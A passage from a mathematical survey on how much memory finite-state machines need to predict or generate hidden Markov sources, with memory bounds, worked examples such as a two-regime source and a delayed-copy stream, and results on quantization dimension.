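The maximum is over all choices of the four states. This κ is the contraction coefficient, and it is below 1 whenever all the transition probabilities are positive. For the two-regime source, the largest ratio is (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 16, which gives κ = 0.6. A direct calculation gives the same value. If the odds on regime 1 are x after accounting for the symbol, they become (1 + 4x)/(4 + x) after the possible switch. On the log-odds scale, the slope of this function is 15/(17 + 4(x + 1/x)), which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 15/25 = 0.6.

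Let e(t) be the distance between the exact and the stored belief after t symbols. The next update leaves at most κ e(t) of it, and rounding adds at most some amount η, so

e(t+1) ≤ κ e(t) + η.

The machine starts with no error, so applying the inequality repeatedly gives e(t) ≤ η(1 + κ + κ² + …) = η/(1 − κ). Choosing η = (1 − κ)ε therefore keeps the error at or below ε at all times.

### The memory theorem

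Each coordinate of an updated belief lies between the smallest and the largest transition probability. The log-odds then lie between −L and L, where L is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. If L is positive, a grid with spacing of at most η needs

K ≤ 1 + (1 + ⌈2L / ((1 − κ)ε)⌉)^(m−1)

states, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In bits, this is about (m − 1) log₂(1/ε) plus a constant that depends on the source. A memory of order log(1/ε) bits can thus answer every question about the future to within a log-probability error of ε, after every past and at any horizon.

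The horizon does not appear because each answer uses the rounded belief only once, whereas a machine that generates a long sequence uses a rounded belief at every step.

Feng and Meng also show that the distant future adds little to the difference between two beliefs. If beliefs u and w agree to within some log error on all events in the next T symbols, they agree over the whole future to within that error plus κ^T d(u, w). With κ = 0.6 and T = 10, the extra term is about 0.006 d(u, w).

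For two hidden states and strictly positive probabilities, they prove that memory of order log(1/ε) is also necessary, except when the two states have the same switching probabilities or the same symbol probabilities. In those cases the output is a series of independent draws, so a predictor with one state gives exact forecasts. In every other case, the exact forecasts for the next symbol are spread too widely for a few stored forecasts to lie close to all of them.

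### The two-regime source with a tolerance of 0.1

With κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the rounding step η is 0.04. Beliefs lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so their log-odds run from −1.386 to 1.386. Seventy steps of just under 0.04 cover that range. They give 71 grid points and, with the starting belief, 72 states, which take seven bits. Here is the machine reading the symbols 1, 1, 0:

| Symbol | Exact belief | Stored belief | Distance before rounding | Distance after rounding |
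|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7400 | 0.7369 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.7775 | 0.7803 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 0.3678 | 0.3740 | 0.009 | 0.027 |

The second 1 removes seven eighths of the existing error, but the 0 removes only about half. A surprising symbol brings the odds close to 1, where the contraction is weakest.

Most of the 72 states are never used. Feng and Meng followed every transition from the starting state until no new states appeared and found only 29 states, which fit in five bits. For example, the grid points in the middle go unused because the belief never falls between 0.37 and 0.63 after the start.

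The machine is also more accurate than the tolerance of 0.1 requires. With two hidden states there is only one log-odds value to round, and rounding to the nearest grid point moves it by at most half a step, or 0.02, so the error never exceeds 0.05. A grid with steps twice as wide would still meet the tolerance and would have 37 states before pruning.

Feng and Meng prove that at least six states are necessary. They compare the pasts 00000, 00010, 01110, 00001, 11101 and 01011, looking at the probability that the next two symbols are 00 and the probability that they are 11. Between any two of these pasts, at least one of the two probabilities differs by a factor of more than e^0.2, so a single stored prediction cannot be within a factor of e^0.1 of the correct value for both pasts.

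Six is in fact enough once the machine has read a few symbols, though Feng and Meng do not give the machine that achieves it. It is the six-state memory that greedy merging produced from the three-symbol windows:

| State: the past ends in | Beliefs | Stored belief | Largest error | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.763–0.782 | 0.773 | 0.054 | 110 | 11 |
| 101 | 0.674–0.705 | 0.690 | 0.072 | 010 | 11 |
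| 001 | 0.629–0.642 | 0.635 | 0.028 | 010 | 11 |
| 110 | 0.358–0.371 | 0.365 | 0.028 | 00 | 101 |
| 010 | 0.295–0.326 | 0.310 | 0.072 | 00 | 101 |
| 00 | 0.218–0.237 | 0.227 | 0.054 | 00 | 001 |

Each state is defined by the last two or three symbols and stores the midpoint, in log-odds, of the beliefs those symbols allow. Errors do not build up, because the machine always has the correct recent symbols. Three more states handle the start, when the machine has read nothing, a single 0 or a single 1. If the update rules may depend on time, as the lower bound allows, those three states are unnecessary and six states is the minimum.

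The same idea works for any tolerance ε if the machine stores just enough recent symbols to confine the belief to an interval at most 2ε wide in log-odds. Another symbol can only narrow that interval, so the stored symbols and the new one always determine the next state. For this source, the number of states grows as (1/ε)^0.54, where 0.54 is the box-counting dimension of the set of beliefs. No machine can achieve a smaller exponent, because every belief must lie close to one of its K answers. The general theorem gives an exponent of 1 for two hidden states.

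### When the contraction is weak

The theorem gives no bound if a zero transition probability makes Δ infinite and κ equal to 1, as in the Even Process. When a 1 arrives, the odds x on state A become 2/x, so the log-odds become log 2 − log x. This reflection preserves distances, so an early rounding error can survive a run of 1s of any length. A 0 then makes state A certain, which a grid of finite log-odds values cannot represent. A small machine may still exist in such cases, and for this source four exact beliefs are enough: the starting belief, the belief after an odd number of opening 1s, and certainty of A or of B.

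Slower mixing requires more states, but the machine remains finite. If the regimes switch with probability s instead of 1/5, then κ = 1 − 2s, and the grid has about log((1 − s)/s)/(sε) points. For s = 0.001 and ε = 0.1 the theorem's count is 69,070 states, or 17 bits, compared with seven bits at s = 1/5. This count allows for the worst possible sequence of symbols. A strictly alternating sequence keeps the odds near 1, where each update removes almost none of the error, but a source that seldom switches rarely emits such a sequence for long.

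A large number of hidden states is a more serious obstacle. The grid has m − 1 dimensions, so 71 points in each direction give 72 states for m = 2 but about 5 × 10¹⁶ for m = 10. Storing one state's label takes only 56 bits, but the full transition table would be too large to build, so the machine would have to compute each update as it went. Feng and Meng's matching lower bound covers only two hidden states. With more, different beliefs can give the same forecast for the next symbol, and Feng and Meng leave open how much memory that could save.

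### Earlier finite-memory filters

Engineers call the belief update a filter. The contraction inequality that Feng and Meng use comes from *Stability and uniform approximation of nonlinear filters using the Hilbert metric* (Le Gland and Oudjane, 2004). That paper uses it to show that particle filters, which represent a belief by a random sample of hidden states, converge to the exact filter uniformly in time if the hidden process mixes well enough.

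A different approach simplifies the hidden state. Pagès and Pham (2005), in *Optimal quantization methods for nonlinear filtering with discrete-time observations*, replaced a continuous hidden state with points on a grid and ran the filter on those points. In their experiments, the approximation was stable when the hidden process mixes. According to *Improved error bounds for quantization based numerical schemes* (2015), however, the proved error bound is the sum of the grid errors from every step, multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of steps. The filter also stores a real-valued weight for each grid point, so it is not a finite-state machine.

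Pham, Runggaldier and Sellami came closer to rounding the belief. In *Approximation by quantization of the filter process*, they put the belief and the observation together on a grid and used simulation to choose the best grid of a given size for each time step. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) builds a finite machine directly. Its algorithm updates a stored belief for each possible symbol and creates a new state only if no existing one lies within (1 − κ)λ of the result, where λ is the permitted error and κ is the contraction coefficient in total variation distance. The error recursion is the same as Feng and Meng's.

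Other filters rebuild the belief from a window of recent observations. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, start from a fixed belief N steps back and update it with the last N observations. They show that, in controlled systems, the performance lost by acting on the rebuilt belief falls exponentially with N if the filter is stable.

Their test for stability tolerates some zeros. For every pair of rows in a probability table, add up the smaller of the two entries in each column; the lowest total is the table's Dobrushin coefficient. Write D_T for the coefficient of the transition table and D_e for that of the emission table. Each update then multiplies the average total variation distance between two beliefs by at most

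(1 − D_T)(2 − D_e),

provided that the assumed starting belief does not rule out a state that is possible. One of their examples has the rows (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0, 1/4). The two zeros make κ equal to 1, but D_T is 1/4, so the product is below 1 whenever D_e exceeds 2/3, which means that the symbols are quite noisy.

Each test covers some cases that the other misses. For the two-regime source, D_T is 0.4 and D_e is 0.2, so the Dobrushin product is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. This is above 1, so the Dobrushin test is inconclusive, but the Hilbert distance still shrinks to at most 0.6 of its value at every step. The Dobrushin test also bounds only an average, so it gives no guarantee for any particular past.

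Informative symbols, like mixing, can make different beliefs converge. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that two beliefs come within a total variation distance of ε in about log²(1/ε) steps if different beliefs lead to clearly different distributions of observations. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) assumes only that the influence of the starting belief fades exponentially while the controller is running, not that each update shrinks the distance between beliefs. Under this assumption, the error falls exponentially with the length of the window.

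### Merged pasts stay merged

If two pasts of the same length lead a recursive predictor to the same memory state, they lead to the same state after every common continuation, so the predictor cannot distinguish them again, even if a later prediction depends on the difference. This does no harm in a source with strong contraction, since beliefs that are close now stay close, but Feng and Meng give a source in which it does great harm.

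In their delayed-copy stream, the first n bits are fair coin tosses, and each later bit copies the one n places before it with a chance of error of (1 − δ)/2. With δ = 0.02, a copy is correct 51 per cent of the time. Any n consecutive bits are still independent fair tosses. If the last n bits contain S ones, the probability that the next n bits are all ones is

((1 + δ)/2)^S × ((1 − δ)/2)^(n−S).

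A forecaster therefore needs only the count S to answer this question. For n = 512, S has 513 possible values, which fit in 10 bits.

Updating the count is harder, because each new bit pushes the oldest one out of the window. With n = 3, the windows 100 and 001 both contain a single 1. If the next bit is 0, they become 000 and 010, with counts of 0 and 1. A machine that stored only the count could not distinguish the original windows, so its updated count would be wrong for at least one of them.

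Any two different windows eventually cause this problem. Appending zeros to both pushes out every bit before the last position where they differ. At that point the windows differ in only one bit, so their counts differ by 1. An exact count therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^n windows, which takes 512 bits of memory in the example.

Allowing some error reduces the memory but does not bring it down to the size of the count. Let r be the root-mean-square error in the count. For r² up to any fixed fraction of n below 1/4, Feng and Meng prove that the best machine needs memory of order

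n/(1 + r²) + log n bits.

The n/(1 + r²) term comes from running the machine forward over the next n bits. When a block of bits leaves the window, the count changes by the number of ones that entered minus the number that left. The number of ones in the old block can therefore be roughly inferred from the machine's successive estimates and the new bits. It cannot be inferred from the new bits alone, because they are noisy copies. The information must have been in the memory at the start, and each block whose length is a large enough multiple of 1 + r² accounts for at least one bit of it. The log n term accounts for forming the first count.

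For n = 512 and δ = 0.02, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the log probability allows r to be about 2.5. Feng and Meng achieve this error with 47 bits. Their machine stores the number of ones in each of the last six complete blocks of 99 bits and in the current partial block. Only the oldest block can be partly outside the window, and the machine treats its ones as evenly spread. A clock for the position within a block would add at most seven more bits. Keeping the error below 0.1 after every possible past requires at least 102 bits, and 174 are enough.

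Average next-symbol loss would not reveal these requirements. A one-state machine that always forecasts 1/2 loses only 0.0003 bits per symbol on this stream. The excess entropy is 0.15 bits, although the statistical complexity is 512 bits. The machine's error in the log probability of 512 ones is 0.45, more than four times the tolerance.

If every copy were perfect, the stream would repeat its first n bits forever and the count would never change. A machine with a clock could count the first block and then stop updating, using n + 1 states. Each window on its own would be exactly as random as in the noisy stream, so the noisy stream requires additional memory only to keep the count up to date.

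## The least loss with K states, and the cost of long generated sequences

A machine that rounds its belief can answer any single question about the future to within a fixed tolerance, but its errors add up over the steps of a long generated sequence. The total error depends on the smallest one-step loss possible with K states.

### A floor set by K forecasts

A recursive predictor with K states can issue at most K different forecasts for the next symbol, one per state. The true forecast depends on the whole past and may take infinitely many values. For a binary source, let R be the true probability that the next symbol is a 1. Whatever state the machine is in, its forecast cannot be closer to R than the nearest of its K values c₁, …, c_K. Placing those values as well as possible gives the smallest mean squared distance:

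M(K) = min over c₁, …, c_K of the average of minⱼ (R − cⱼ)²

By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy between two forecasts of a binary symbol is at least twice the squared difference between their probabilities, in nats. Hence

one-step excess loss ≥ 2 M(K) nats.

For larger alphabets, the distance between forecasts is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

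The argument doesn't use the rule that updates the states, so it also covers machines that change their tables from step to step. In *Provable superior accuracy in machine learned quantum models*, Yang, Garner and colleagues (2021) had bounded the loss of K-state machines by trying every way of merging a process's causal states, a method that works when the process has finitely many causal states. Feng and Meng extended the idea to every source with a finite alphabet.

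For the two-regime source, the floor is close to what small machines achieve. Each machine in the table stores only a few recent symbols.

| States K | Floor 2M(K) | What the machine stores | Its one-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 bits | nothing | 0.1165 bits |
| 2 | 0.0065 bits | the last symbol | 0.0074 bits |
| 3 | 0.0035 bits | whether the past ends in 0, 01 or 11 | 0.0040 bits |
| 4 | 0.0006 bits | the last two symbols | 0.0007 bits |
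| 10 | 0.000018 bits | whether the past ends in 111, 011, 001, 0101 or 1101, or in one of these with 0 and 1 swapped | 0.000020 bits |

Feng and Meng computed the floors for 3 and 10 states by listing the forecasts after all 65,536 pasts of length 16 and finding the best K values exactly with dynamic programming. Symbols older than those 16 can change M(K) by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. We calculated the other floors and the losses ourselves. Every loss is within 15 per cent of its floor, so no other design with the same number of states could do much better on this source.

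This lower bound does not apply to quantum memories. Yang and colleagues trained some that were more accurate than any classical predictor of the same size. In *Dimension reduction in quantum sampling of stochastic processes*, Yang, Florido-Llinàs and colleagues (2024) compressed such memories further with a small loss of accuracy.

### Quantization dimension

For large K, what matters is how fast M(K) falls. The quantization dimension d measures this:

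d = lim log K / log(1/√M(K)), as K grows,

so M(K) falls roughly as K^(−2/d). If R is spread evenly along an interval, K values divide the interval into K equal pieces, the typical error is proportional to 1/K, and d is 1. A smaller d means that extra states reduce the loss faster. This is the dimension of order 2, because it uses squared errors. Other orders r use the average of the r-th power of the error.

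There is an explicit formula for self-similar distributions, which consist of smaller copies of themselves. Suppose copy i has probability pᵢ and is smaller than the whole by a factor sᵢ, and the copies do not overlap. Kesseböhmer, Niemann and Zhu (2022), in *Quantization dimensions of compactly supported probability measures via Rényi dimensions*, recall the result of Graf and Luschgy that d solves

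Σᵢ (pᵢ sᵢ²)^(d/(d+2)) = 1.

The expression pᵢ sᵢ² comes from the best way to place K points. A cell with probability p and width s contributes about p s² to the mean squared error, and a good placement makes these contributions roughly equal. If each is about τ, the number of cells K grows as τ^(−d/(d+2)). The total error is about Kτ, which scales as K^(−2/d).

For the uneven Cantor set used earlier, where a point falls in the left-hand piece with probability 0.9 at every stage, the formula becomes 0.1^(d/(d+2)) + 0.0111^(d/(d+2)) = 1. The solution is d = 0.54, which lies between the set's information dimension, 0.30, and its box-counting dimension, 0.63.

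The three numbers differ because they weight rare regions differently. Box-counting covers every region equally finely, while squared error allows rare regions to be covered more coarsely, so d is smaller than 0.63. The information dimension is based on entropy, and a rarely used label adds little entropy. Here every label counts as a full state, however rarely the machine uses it, so d is larger than 0.30.

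The quantization dimension varies between these two values as the order r changes. As r goes to zero, the error becomes a geometric mean. According to *Quantization dimension and stability for infinite self-similar measures* (2020), Graf and Luschgy proved that for separated self-similar distributions, the dimension for this error equals the Hausdorff dimension, which is also the information dimension. For large r, rare, badly covered places dominate the error, and the quantization dimension in the Cantor set example approaches 0.63. Kesseböhmer and colleagues also proved that if the quantization dimension equals the box-counting dimension at one order, they are equal at every order. That happens when the probability is spread evenly over the set, as when both pieces of the Cantor set have probability 1/2.

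The two-regime source isn't exactly self-similar, because its update functions are curved and the probability of each symbol depends on the belief. Kesseböhmer and colleagues proved that the dimension still exists for contracting functions of this kind if the influence of old symbols fades fast enough, even when the ranges of the functions overlap. To find it, we take every word of length L, multiply its probability by the squared width of its belief interval, raise the product to the power d/(d+2), and add up the results. The dimension is the value of d at which the sum neither grows nor shrinks as L increases. Going from two intervals to four and from four to eight both give

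d = 0.50.

Since M(K) falls roughly as K⁻⁴, the number of states needed for a loss of δ grows roughly as (1/δ)^0.25. The best trade-off curve gave only a lower bound of order (1/δ)^0.18. Belief cells of equal width need about (1/δ)^0.27 states, so they are nearly but not quite optimal in number of states.

### Adding up T steps

The total forecast loss over T symbols is the sum of the T one-step losses, so a K-state predictor that generates from its own forecasts has

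total forecast loss ≥ 2T M(K) nats.

To keep the total at or below ε, M(K) must be at most ε/(2T). If M(K) falls no faster than K^(−2/d), the machine needs of order (T/ε)^(d/2) states, or

log₂ K ≥ (d/2) log₂(T/ε) − constant.

The required memory therefore grows with the logarithm of the length of the sequence.

Feng and Meng proved that the memory is of order log(T/ε) bits for every stationary source with two hidden states and positive probabilities, except when its output is a series of independent draws. The main step in their proof shows that an interval of length h contains the true forecast with probability at most a constant times h^(d*), for some d* > 0. If a machine has K forecasts and r is a suitable multiple of K^(−1/d*), the intervals of radius r around those forecasts together contain the true forecast with probability at most 1/2. The true forecast is therefore further than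 r from all K forecasts at least half the time, so M(K) is at least r²/2, which is of order K^(−2/d*).

The proof of the bound on intervals works backwards through the past in blocks of k symbols. It compares two blocks, each repeating a single symbol k times, where the two symbols favour the hidden states differently. If k is large enough, the two blocks lead to separate ranges of beliefs, so a short target interval is compatible with at most one of them. Each block occurs with probability at least β^k, where β is the smallest emission probability, so each step back of k symbols rules out at least that share of the remaining probability. The argument works even when the ranges of beliefs after a single symbol overlap.

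The memory must grow with T for many other sources too. In any stationary source with a finite alphabet whose true forecasts take infinitely many values, M(K) is positive for every K, so with K fixed, 2T M(K) exceeds any fixed total budget ε once T is large enough. Feng and Meng also showed that a two-state source needs memory of order log T even if the machine makes only one long forecast from a known starting point and never reads any data.

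### The matching constructions and their coefficients

Feng and Meng match the lower bound by rounding the belief after every symbol, as in the previous section, with a finer grid. A worst-case guarantee requires the log error for every word of up to T symbols to be at most ε. The one-step errors add up, so each can be at most ε/T, and the grid needs a number of points proportional to T/ε in each of its m − 1 directions. This gives

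(m − 1) log₂(T/ε) + constant bits.

A limit on total forecast loss is easier to meet, because the loss is quadratic in small errors. If every forecast probability is within a log error ξ of the true one, the one-step loss is at most (e^ξ − 1)² nats. An error of about √(ε/T) is therefore small enough, and the leading term is half as large:

((m − 1)/2) log₂(T/ε) + constant bits.

With two hidden states, the coefficients of log₂(T/ε) are 1 for the worst-case guarantee and 1/2 for total loss. The explicit lower bound that Feng and Meng derive for the two-regime source has a coefficient of only 0.065 in both cases. The upper coefficients are large because they count an evenly spaced grid over the whole interval, including gaps that contain no beliefs. The lower one is small because it comes from the most crowded place in the distribution of forecasts, the end of a long run of identical symbols.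 There a symbol can have a probability of 0.74, and an update can shrink differences to a tenth of their size. The coefficient is half of d* = log 0.74 / log 0.0986 = 0.13. Because the bound must hold for every interval, it uses this value everywhere, although most pasts lead to forecasts that are more spread out.

For total loss, the quantization dimension gives the correct coefficient, d/2 = 0.25, if some recursive machine can achieve the floor. Such a machine exists for the two-regime source. The following argument for this is ours.

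Choose a threshold τ. For each past, store the shortest string w of recent symbols for which

P(w) × (width of the forecast interval after w)² ≤ τ.

Adding a new symbol to w makes the string less probable and its interval narrower. The longer string therefore also meets the condition, so w and the new symbol always determine the next stored string. Each of the K states contributes at most τ to the mean squared error, so the total is at most Kτ. The calculation that gave the dimension shows that the number of such strings grows as τ^(−d/(d+2)). The mean squared error is then of order K^(−2/d), the same order as the floor, and the one-step loss is at most a constant times this error. Kesseböhmer and colleagues use a similar rule to build good sets of points, splitting cells until probability times size falls below a threshold, but they do not require that the sets support updating.

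The smallest machine with a total loss of ε on this source therefore needs about 0.25 log₂(T/ε) bits of memory, plus a constant. Making the sequence 100 times longer adds about 1.7 bits.

### State counts at a tolerance of 0.1

Feng and Meng constructed explicit machines for the two-regime source with ε = 0.1. In the worst-case rows, the log error must be at most 0.1 for every word of up to T symbols, after every past. In the other rows, the total forecast loss must be at most 0.1 nats. The reachable states are those that can be reached from the starting state by following transitions.

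| Criterion | T | Lower bound | Full grid | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 100 | 6 | 4,590 | 257 (9 bits) |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 11 | 458,825 | 3,139 (12 bits) |
| Total forecast loss | 100 | 4 | 225 | 51 (6 bits) |
| Total forecast loss | 10,000 | 11 | 2,198 | 183 (8 bits) |

The general formula gives no useful lower bound here. At T = 10,000, its bound is 0.78 states. The bounds of 4 and 11 come from the computed floors for 3 and 10 states. For example, 2 × 100 × M(3) is 0.245 nats, which exceeds 0.1, so three states are too few at T = 100. The bound of 6 comes from the six pasts in the previous section that no two-symbol forecast can merge.

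The number of reachable states grows much more slowly than the grids. When T rises 100-fold, the worst-case grid becomes 100 times finer, but the number of reachable states rises only 12-fold. For total loss, the grid becomes about 10 times finer and the number of reachable states rises 3.6-fold. These increases are about what we would expect if the reachable points follow a set of box-counting dimension 0.54, since 100^0.54 is 12 and 10^0.54 is 3.5. Pruning therefore reduces the coefficients from 1 and 1/2 to about 0.54 and 0.27.

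Much smaller machines meet the limit on total loss. A machine that stores the last two symbols loses 0.0007 bits per step, which adds up to 0.07 bits, or 0.05 nats, over 100 steps. Its four states match the lower bound, so four is the minimum at T = 100. At T = 10,000, the threshold rule gives a 12-state machine that records which of 12 strings the past ends in: 111, 011, 0101, 1101, 0001, 1001, or one of these with 0 and 1 swapped. By our calculation, its total loss is 0.088 nats, so the minimum is 11 or 12 states. Both machines use a clock to handle the opening symbols, as the lower bounds allow. Without a clock, the four-state machine needs three extra states for the start.

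The number of states needed for a worst-case guarantee is known less precisely. Storing just enough symbols to keep every one-step error below ε/T takes on the order of (T/ε)^0.54 states, while the only general lower bound is the one for total loss, of order (T/ε)^0.25. For particular words, a better choice of stored beliefs can prevent errors from accumulating. Feng and Meng tested a generator with a 17-point grid after the past 0110100111, and its log error for a run of T ones grew in proportion to T. Adding the two beliefs that long runs of 0s and 1s approach stopped the growth for that word, and the machine still fitted in four bits. The total loss averaged over all words continued to grow in proportion to T, as the lower bound on loss requires.

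### Drawing the hidden state once

The dependence on T arises because the machine's emitted symbols must determine its state. The one-bit simulator described earlier avoids it by drawing a hidden regime at random once and then running the source's own dynamics. When a forecast is requested, Feng and Meng do the same, taking the probabilities for the draw from the rounded belief.

The machine approximates only once, at the start, and then follows the true model exactly. Its probabilities for generated words of any length are therefore as accurate as the rounding machine's single predictions.

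For the two-regime source with a tolerance of 0.1, this takes 31 states, 29 for the rounding machine and two for the private regime. They fit in five bits for sequences of any length, while the 3,139-state generator at T = 10,000 needs 12 bits. Feng and Meng show that the memory is of order log(1/ε) bits for two-state sources, whatever the length. Less would not be enough, because even the first generated symbol must have nearly the right probability after every past.

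The floor 2T M(K) does not apply because the visible symbols no longer reveal the machine's state. Someone who sees only the output has to update a belief about the private regime, and that belief can take infinitely many values. The probabilities of the next symbol given the earlier output therefore also take infinitely many values, although the simulator has only two states and never computes them. As a result, the machine can produce samples but cannot report how probable its output was. The simulation also overwrites the stored belief, so a machine that must later return to watching the real source has to store both that belief and the simulation's state.

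### Generators smaller than predictors

Feng and Meng credit this way of starting a generator to earlier work by Löhr and Ay on the relation between prediction and generation. In *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures* (2010), Löhr treats statistical complexity as one of many measures of the size of the smallest model in a class. The past must determine the states of an exact predictor, but generators don't have this restriction, so they form a wider class that can contain smaller models. Generative complexity therefore never exceeds statistical complexity, as *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) explains.

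A generator found by Löhr shows that a generator's state can have strictly lower entropy than an exact predictor's, even when the predictor has only two states. The example is a binary sequence that switches symbol with probability p at each step, for p below 1/2. An exact predictor stores the last symbol, which takes one bit. Löhr's generator has three states with probabilities 1/2 − p, 2p and 1/2 − p. The middle state produces the nearly random behaviour, and the other two produce the remaining tendency to repeat. At p = 0.45 the generator is in the middle state 90% of the time, and the entropy of its state is 0.57 bits, compared with an excess entropy of only 0.007 bits.

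Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, proved that Löhr's generator is not the smallest. They found the generator with the least entropy for every binary sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. It never needs more than two states, but it takes one of three forms depending on the probabilities. The difference in entropy between the predictor and the smallest generator is largest when the sequence is almost a series of independent coin tosses. The predictor still needs a full bit when p is just below 1/2 and nothing when p is exactly 1/2, whereas the entropy of the smallest generator changes smoothly.

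These savings are in entropy, so they help when many generators share one store. A single generator for such a sequence still needs two states, as many as the predictor. For the two-regime source, the generator and predictor also differ in their number of states, and Feng and Meng's results show that this difference persists for approximate machines that have to generate long sequences.

### A budget for each symbol

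The other way to remove the dependence on T is to change the error budget. If the permitted loss is a nats per symbol, the total budget is aT, and the factor T cancels from both sides of the floor:

a ≥ 2 M(K).

The required memory is then of order log(1/a) bits for a two-state source, however long the sequence is. With a = 0.001 nats, the two-regime source needs four states. Three states lose at least 0.0025 nats, while four states that record the last two symbols lose 0.0005 nats.

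Perplexity, the usual score for language models, sets a budget of this kind because it is the exponential of the average log loss. The best possible perplexity for the two-regime source is 1.8448, and the four-state machine reaches 1.8457. But over 10,000 symbols, the machine's total forecast loss is about 4.7 nats, so the true source typically assigns its own sequences more than 100 times the probability that the machine assigns them.

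The right loss budget depends on the use. By Pinsker's inequality, a total loss of 0.1 nats keeps the error in the probability of any event in the next T symbols to at most 22 percentage points, averaged over pasts, and this bound scales with the square root of the total loss. A total of 4.7 nats gives no useful guarantee for events that depend on the whole sequence, such as the exact number of alarms in 10,000 steps. If only the average quality of the next forecast matters, a per-symbol budget is enough and the small machine is adequate. The same choice arises when a recurrent network imitates a larger language model, as a later section explains.

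### What remains unproved

The floor 2T M(K) holds for every source with a finite alphabet, and the rounding machines work for any number of hidden states if all the transition probabilities are positive. For more than two hidden states, however, no one has proved that memory of order log(T/ε) is necessary in general. The existing argument for two states relies on the forecast for the next symbol determining the belief, but with more states the forecast determines only part of it. With three hidden states and a binary alphabet, for example, the beliefs vary in two directions but the forecast is a single number, so many different beliefs give the same forecast. A proof would have to show that the forecasts themselves are spread out.

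It is also unknown which sources have recursive machines that achieve the floor, a question Feng and Meng leave open. The floor is calculated as if a machine could choose its K forecasts afresh at every step, with each new state depending on the entire past. A recursive machine cannot separate pasts that it has already merged, which is why maintaining the count in the delayed-copy stream took so much memory. The threshold rule avoids this problem for the two-regime source because stored strings remain short enough after every update and different strings lead to separate beliefs. When the update functions overlap, several strings can lead to almost the same belief, so the rule uses more states than the floor requires.

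They also leave open whether making random choices while reading the data could reduce the memory needed. The private generator reads its data deterministically and uses random numbers only when it starts to simulate. The present lower bounds would not cover a machine that updated its memory at random if its loss were measured on the forecast averaged over those random choices.

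## Sources with a countable list of predictive states

Unlike the two-regime source, many simpler sources have predictive states that form an infinite list, and they spend most of their time in the first few states. A machine can store those few exactly and merge the rest.

### The truncated counter

A renewal process emits a 1 when an event occurs and a 0 otherwise, and the gaps between events are independent draws from one distribution. It is a standard model for neuron spikes and earthquakes. Let F(n) be the probability that a gap contains exactly n 0s, w(n) the probability that it contains at least n, and μ the average number of 0s in a gap. Marzen and Crutchfield proved in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (2014) that a predictor needs only the count of 0s since the last event. The count equals n with probability w(n)/(μ + 1), and when it does,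 the next symbol is a 1 with probability F(n)/w(n).

They also showed that the list of causal states is finite in only two cases. In the first, gaps have a maximum length. In the second, the gap distribution is geometric beyond some count, possibly with a repeating cycle, so the chance of an event stops depending on the exact count. In every other renewal process, each count is its own causal state.

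The truncated counter is a recursive predictor with N + 1 states, 0, 1, …, N, where state N stands for all counts of N or more. A 0 moves it up one state, or leaves it in state N, and a 1 returns it to state 0. A window of N symbols gives exactly the same forecasts, since it also merges all counts of N or more, but it uses a separate state for every N-symbol word.

Only the last state causes any loss. Suppose that the event probabilities for counts of N and above lie between a and b and have the average c. The variance bound used earlier for belief cells gives

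one-step excess loss ≤ P(count ≥ N) × (c − a)(b − c) / [c(1 − c)] nats.

The bound is the probability of the merged tail times the difference between the predictions of the states in it, so merging adds little error if the tail is rare or its states give similar predictions.

### The Simple Nonunifilar Source

The Simple Nonunifilar Source, whose trade-off curve appeared earlier with 0 and 1 swapped, has two hidden states. State A always emits a 0 and then moves to B with probability p. State B emits a 1 and returns to A with probability q, and otherwise emits a 0 and stays. The source is always in A after it emits a 1, so the gaps between 1s are independent and the output is a renewal process.

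After n 0s, the source is still in A with probability

vₙ = (q − p)(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ − p(1 − q)ⁿ] when p ≠ q,

vₙ = 1 / [1 + np/(1 − p)] when p = q.

| Switching probabilities | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, q = 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.174 | 0.009 | 0 |
| p = 1/4, q = 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.643 | 0.587 | 0.504 | 0.5 |
| p = q = 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0 |

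When p and q differ, the distance to the limit shrinks at each step by a factor that approaches

r = (1 − the larger probability) / (1 − the smaller one),

which is 2/3 in both of the unequal rows. When p = q, the move from A to B is equally likely to have happened at any of the n steps. The odds on B therefore grow only in proportion to n, and vₙ falls like 1/n.

These formulas give the number of occupied boxes of side e. For unequal p and q, all beliefs after about log(1/e)/log(1/r) steps fit in one or two boxes, so the box-counting dimension is zero, as it was for the three-state source whose dimension was estimated at 0.3. Marzen and Crutchfield give a count of (1/e)² for this case, but this contradicts their figure caption, which describes growth slower than any power of 1/e. For p = q, neighbouring beliefs are about 1/n² apart. Roughly the first √(1/e) of them each occupy a separate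 box, and the rest together occupy about the same number of boxes, so the dimension is 1/2 even though the set is countable.

This dimension says little about the memory that good prediction takes, because the boxes near the limit hold very rare beliefs. At p = q = 1/2, the count reaches N with probability (N + 2)/2^(N+1), and the chance of an event after n 0s is n/(2(n + 1)). Putting these into the bound gives

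one-step excess loss < 1 / [2^(N+1) (N + 1)²] nats.

The true losses, which we calculated from the same probabilities, are smaller still:

| N | States | Probability of the merged tail | One-step excess loss | Lost future information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.133 bits | 0.147 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.0109 bits | 0.0138 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.0022 bits | 0.0030 bits |
| 4 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.00016 bits | 0.00024 bits |
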